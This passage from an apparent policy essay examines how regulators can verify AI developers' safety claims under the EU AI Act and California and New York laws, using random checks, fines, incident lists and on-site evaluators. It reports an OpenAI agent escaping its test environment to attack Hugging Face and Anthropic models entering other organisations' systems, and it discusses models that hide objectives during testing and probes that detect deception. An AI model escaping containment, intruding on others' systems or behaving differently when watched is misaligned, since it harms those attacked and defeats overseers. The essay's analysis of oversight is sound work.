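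The Commission chose the recipients for specific reasons rather than at random. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the safety requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The copyright requests went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it is predictable. A developer that keeps talking to the Commission can expect fewer formal questions, and it may face no fine for what it says informally.

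Staffing also limits how often the Commission can check. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### California and New York

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU rules with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as they stood in January 2026. Both state laws require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both also require quarterly summaries of internal model use, and confidential summaries of risk, but not the underlying test data. California protects certain employees who report wrongdoing, and New York requires developers to register.

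According to Kwon and Casper, neither state law has an independent way to verify what developers report. This matters more than the size of any fine because, under the rule for random checks, the fine needed to deter a lie grows without limit as the chance of a check falls towards zero. Without such verification, a false summary would come to light only through an employee, a leak or an accident.

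California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party to judge a model's safety, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's focus on catastrophic risk but dropped this way of verifying developers' claims about that risk.

### Which mechanism fits which claim

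Much depends on who creates the information, since the regulator can secretly vary only what it supplies.

| Claim | Who creates the information | What could test it | What defeats the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | The developer, or the regulator if it runs the test | A secret test drawn from a large stock; coded samples | A leak; a model that behaves differently under test |
| Safeguard coverage | The developer | A random check after the developer has described every safeguard, backed by a fine | A single hidden failure, if checks are few and the fine is small |
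| Incidents | The developer and whoever was harmed | Comparing the developer's list with victims' records and tips | Incidents that nobody has noticed |
| Internal deployment | The developer | Random checks of a complete list of systems; informants | Systems missing from the list |
| Framework changes | The developer, in a public document | Comparing the old text with the new | Old versions that the developer has withdrawn or overwritten |

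### Lying and not volunteering

A developer can leave a regulator badly informed without saying anything false. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Virkkunen said in November that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

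Random checks can expose a false report, but if the developer never mentions an incident, there is no claim to check. The regulator can address this by asking for a complete list of incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Leaving out a known incident makes the answer incomplete, and Article 101 of the AI Act allows the same fine for an incomplete answer as for a false one.

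The regulator is more likely to catch an omission if it doesn't say which incidents it already knows about. Suppose there have been ten incidents and victims have privately told the regulator about two. A developer that leaves out three at random has a 53% chance of omitting at least one of those two. (This calculation isn't taken from a paper.) Incidents reported in newspapers don't help, because the developer will be careful to include them.

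Victims can know a lot about an attack. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the one against it, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Before that review, it could have left all three off its list in good faith. The regulator should therefore ask how the developer looked for incidents as well as how many it found.

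The Commission's authority over these incidents is in dispute. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the threat of a fine for hiding such an incident may be unenforceable.

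### Systems that never leave the company

A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. These models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones, and may be able to change code or start training runs. A public model generates user reports and press coverage. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such signals, so regulators can't tell which systems exist and don't know what to ask for.

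Random checks of the systems a developer lists can't select the ones it leaves out, however large the fine. If a developer has 50 internal systems and lists 40, the regulator could check all 40 without drawing any of the missing ten. The regulator needs a list the developer didn't write, which it might compile from records of computing power or reports by employees. An open letter described by Uuk urges the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing use, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

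The laws leave other gaps. According to Kwon and Casper, both state laws use the word "extensively" to define which internal use they cover, without saying what it means. The EU requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material and could take advantage of this without making a false statement.

### Changes to safety frameworks

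Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests they will run and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. The frameworks are public, so the regulator can check how they have changed without secrecy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) asks how many of the important changes a reader would learn about from the developer's announcement or list of changes.

Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve from 12 developers. The 43 texts included those that a developer had changed without changing the version label. He traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a danger threshold, who had to act, or how strongly the developer was bound. The developers' accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three-quarters of the changes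 weakened or removed a commitment. The accounts did not clearly identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Carelessness alone does not easily explain that difference. Zhu notes that if the people who write the announcements overlook changes made elsewhere in the company, they should miss improvements as often as cuts. However, the coding involved a good deal of judgement. An AI system did the first pass, Zhu reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person coded independently. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another, which makes weakening look more common.

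California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to send each update to the AI Office. Neither requires a list of what changed. Zhu recommends one, which would take a developer little work. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons. For one revision that Zhu traced in full, the comparison showed all five material changes, while the written summaries clearly identified only three. Such a list is easy to verify as long as the old text survives, but developers had replaced nine files without giving them a new version number.

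### When an honest developer is wrong

All the mechanisms so far try to make the developer report what it knows. But a developer can honestly report that its model passed every safety test even if the model is dangerous, because AI models sometimes behave differently when tested. Seth and Sankarapu argue that tests of behaviour can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

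In the licence example, if dangerous models of this kind pass as often as safe ones, a pass leaves the regulator's belief at 0.7. Choosing the test at random doesn't help, and neither does a fine, since the developer hasn't lied. Behavioural tests are still good evidence for other claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept them to show that a model has a particular ability and to set limits on bias.

They propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as linear probes, simple classifiers that look for patterns in its internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even with that accuracy, there could be many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would flag nearly 1,100, and only about 9% of those would be deceptive (my arithmetic). The study also used realistic but artificial cases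 of concealment, so the probes may do worse on kinds of deception that nobody has staged.

Seth and Sankarapu say that outside evaluators usually lack the access to run such checks. The European Commission can now demand that access under its procedural rules, including the right to inspect and modify the model's state while it is running. The remaining problem is scientific. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for reading a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to settle the question.

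### What the EU's fines can deter

The rule for random checks shows how much checking the EU's maximum fine would require. The share of claims to check must be at least B/(B + F), where B is what a successful lie is worth and F is the fine. Suppose that an honest answer would cost the developer a launch worth a certain share of its annual turnover, and that F is 3% of turnover. (These assumptions and the calculations in this subsection come from no paper.)

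| Value of the launch, as a share of turnover | Claims to check if a liar loses the launch | Claims to check if it keeps the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 33% |
| 3% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 77% | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 91% | No amount is enough |

If the regulator checks only one claim in ten, the maximum fine deters a lie only when the launch is worth no more than a third of 1% of annual turnover, which is little more than a day's revenue. The fine alone is therefore too small to deter lies about a major model. Much of the deterrence comes from the threat of losing the launch. The European Commission can also keep a model off the market, and in urgent cases its procedural rules let it do so before it has completed its investigation.

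The regulator can check fewer claims if honesty would only delay the launch. For a launch that brings in 10% of turnover over a year, a six-week delay costs about 1.2% of turnover, and the regulator has to check about 28% of claims. Smaller companies also risk a larger share of their turnover because of the €15 million alternative. A company with a turnover of €100 million could lose 15% of it, so for a launch worth 10% of turnover the regulator would have to check only 40% of claims.

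The actual fine may be lower than the maximum. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. The Commission can fine only developers that acted intentionally or negligently, so one that made a mistake despite taking care should not be fined. This makes high fines less dangerous for honest developers.

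The Commission has five years to fine a developer for a false answer, and each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the Commission has a 10% chance of checking an old claim each year, it has a 41% chance of checking it within five years. For a developer that keeps what it earned from the launch, this reduces the fine needed to deter a false answer from 10 times the value of the launch to about 2.4 times. Later checks work only if the developer has to keep its records that long, and they don't undo any harm the model has caused in the meantime.

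### Due process and equal treatment

A regulator that fines a developer for contradicting a secret test must eventually show the developer its evidence. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, the developer has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and can see the documents cited in them, with confidential information removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file, but they can't share it with the developer. The regulator can therefore keep secret which test it drew while the developer is answering the request, but it should assume that any test it uses as evidence in a case may leak, and should retire that test.

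The same rules may discourage informants. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a case agrees that it may show them to the other side under these procedures. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances if disclosing them would do too much harm, but an employee may not want to rely on this exception. Requesting documents from several companies at once would make it harder to tell which case began with a tip.

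A lottery can also look unfair, because two developers that made the same claim may face different checks. But each had the same chance of being checked, which is arguably fairer than excusing companies because they have been talking to the regulator. Giving developers different tests is harder to defend if some tests are more difficult. The regulator could mostly avoid this problem by using versions of equal accuracy and difficulty.

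### Trade secrets, burden and a small industry

Developers also worry about trade secrets, and the more people have access to a model, the easier it is to steal. The European Commission's procedural rules bind outside experts to confidentiality and require the Commission to assess their security before appointing them. This lowers the risk without removing it, so it makes sense for regulators to ask for model weights only when a less sensitive kind of access isn't enough. Random checks help because the regulator needs to see only the records it draws.

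Random checks and secretly varied requests limit the work of answering, though developers must still keep every record in a form the regulator can check. This probably costs a large developer little compared with a launch. A small company might reasonably ask for fewer or simpler requests, as long as they remain unpredictable.

There are only a few frontier developers, so randomly choosing which ones to check works poorly. If there were five and each had an independent 25% chance of being checked each year, there would be about a 24% chance that the regulator checked none of them in a given year. The regulator would do better to check every developer each year and randomly choose which claims to verify. Repeated dealings also let developers learn which questions the regulator favours and share what they learn. But a developer that expects to ask for many approvals has more to lose if the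 regulator stops trusting it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Instead of sending requests, regulators could place evaluators inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator already does something like this by keeping inspectors on site with immediate access to monitoring data. An evaluator who works alongside the developer's staff can watch tests as they happen, so the developer can't easily run 20 and report the best three. The evaluator may also notice internal systems that the developer left off its list.

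Much depends on whether the developer can refuse the evaluator access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described the situation in May 2026, when the European Commission could not yet demand access and relied on companies to offer it. OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. The Commission could infer little about safety from a refusal, because a developer with a safe model may also refuse for fear of theft.

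An evaluator who depends on the developer for pay or future work has the same reason to please it as the auditors in Gujarat had to please the plants. The Gujarat reforms could help here, and the regulator could also rotate evaluators between companies. When the Commission appoints experts, it already has to consider shared ownership and staff, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. But Article 92 provides for evaluations with a stated purpose, not a permanent presence.

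Evaluators and formal requests work well together. An evaluator who finds an unlisted system can tell the regulator exactly what to ask about, and the developer can be fined if it answers a formal request falsely.
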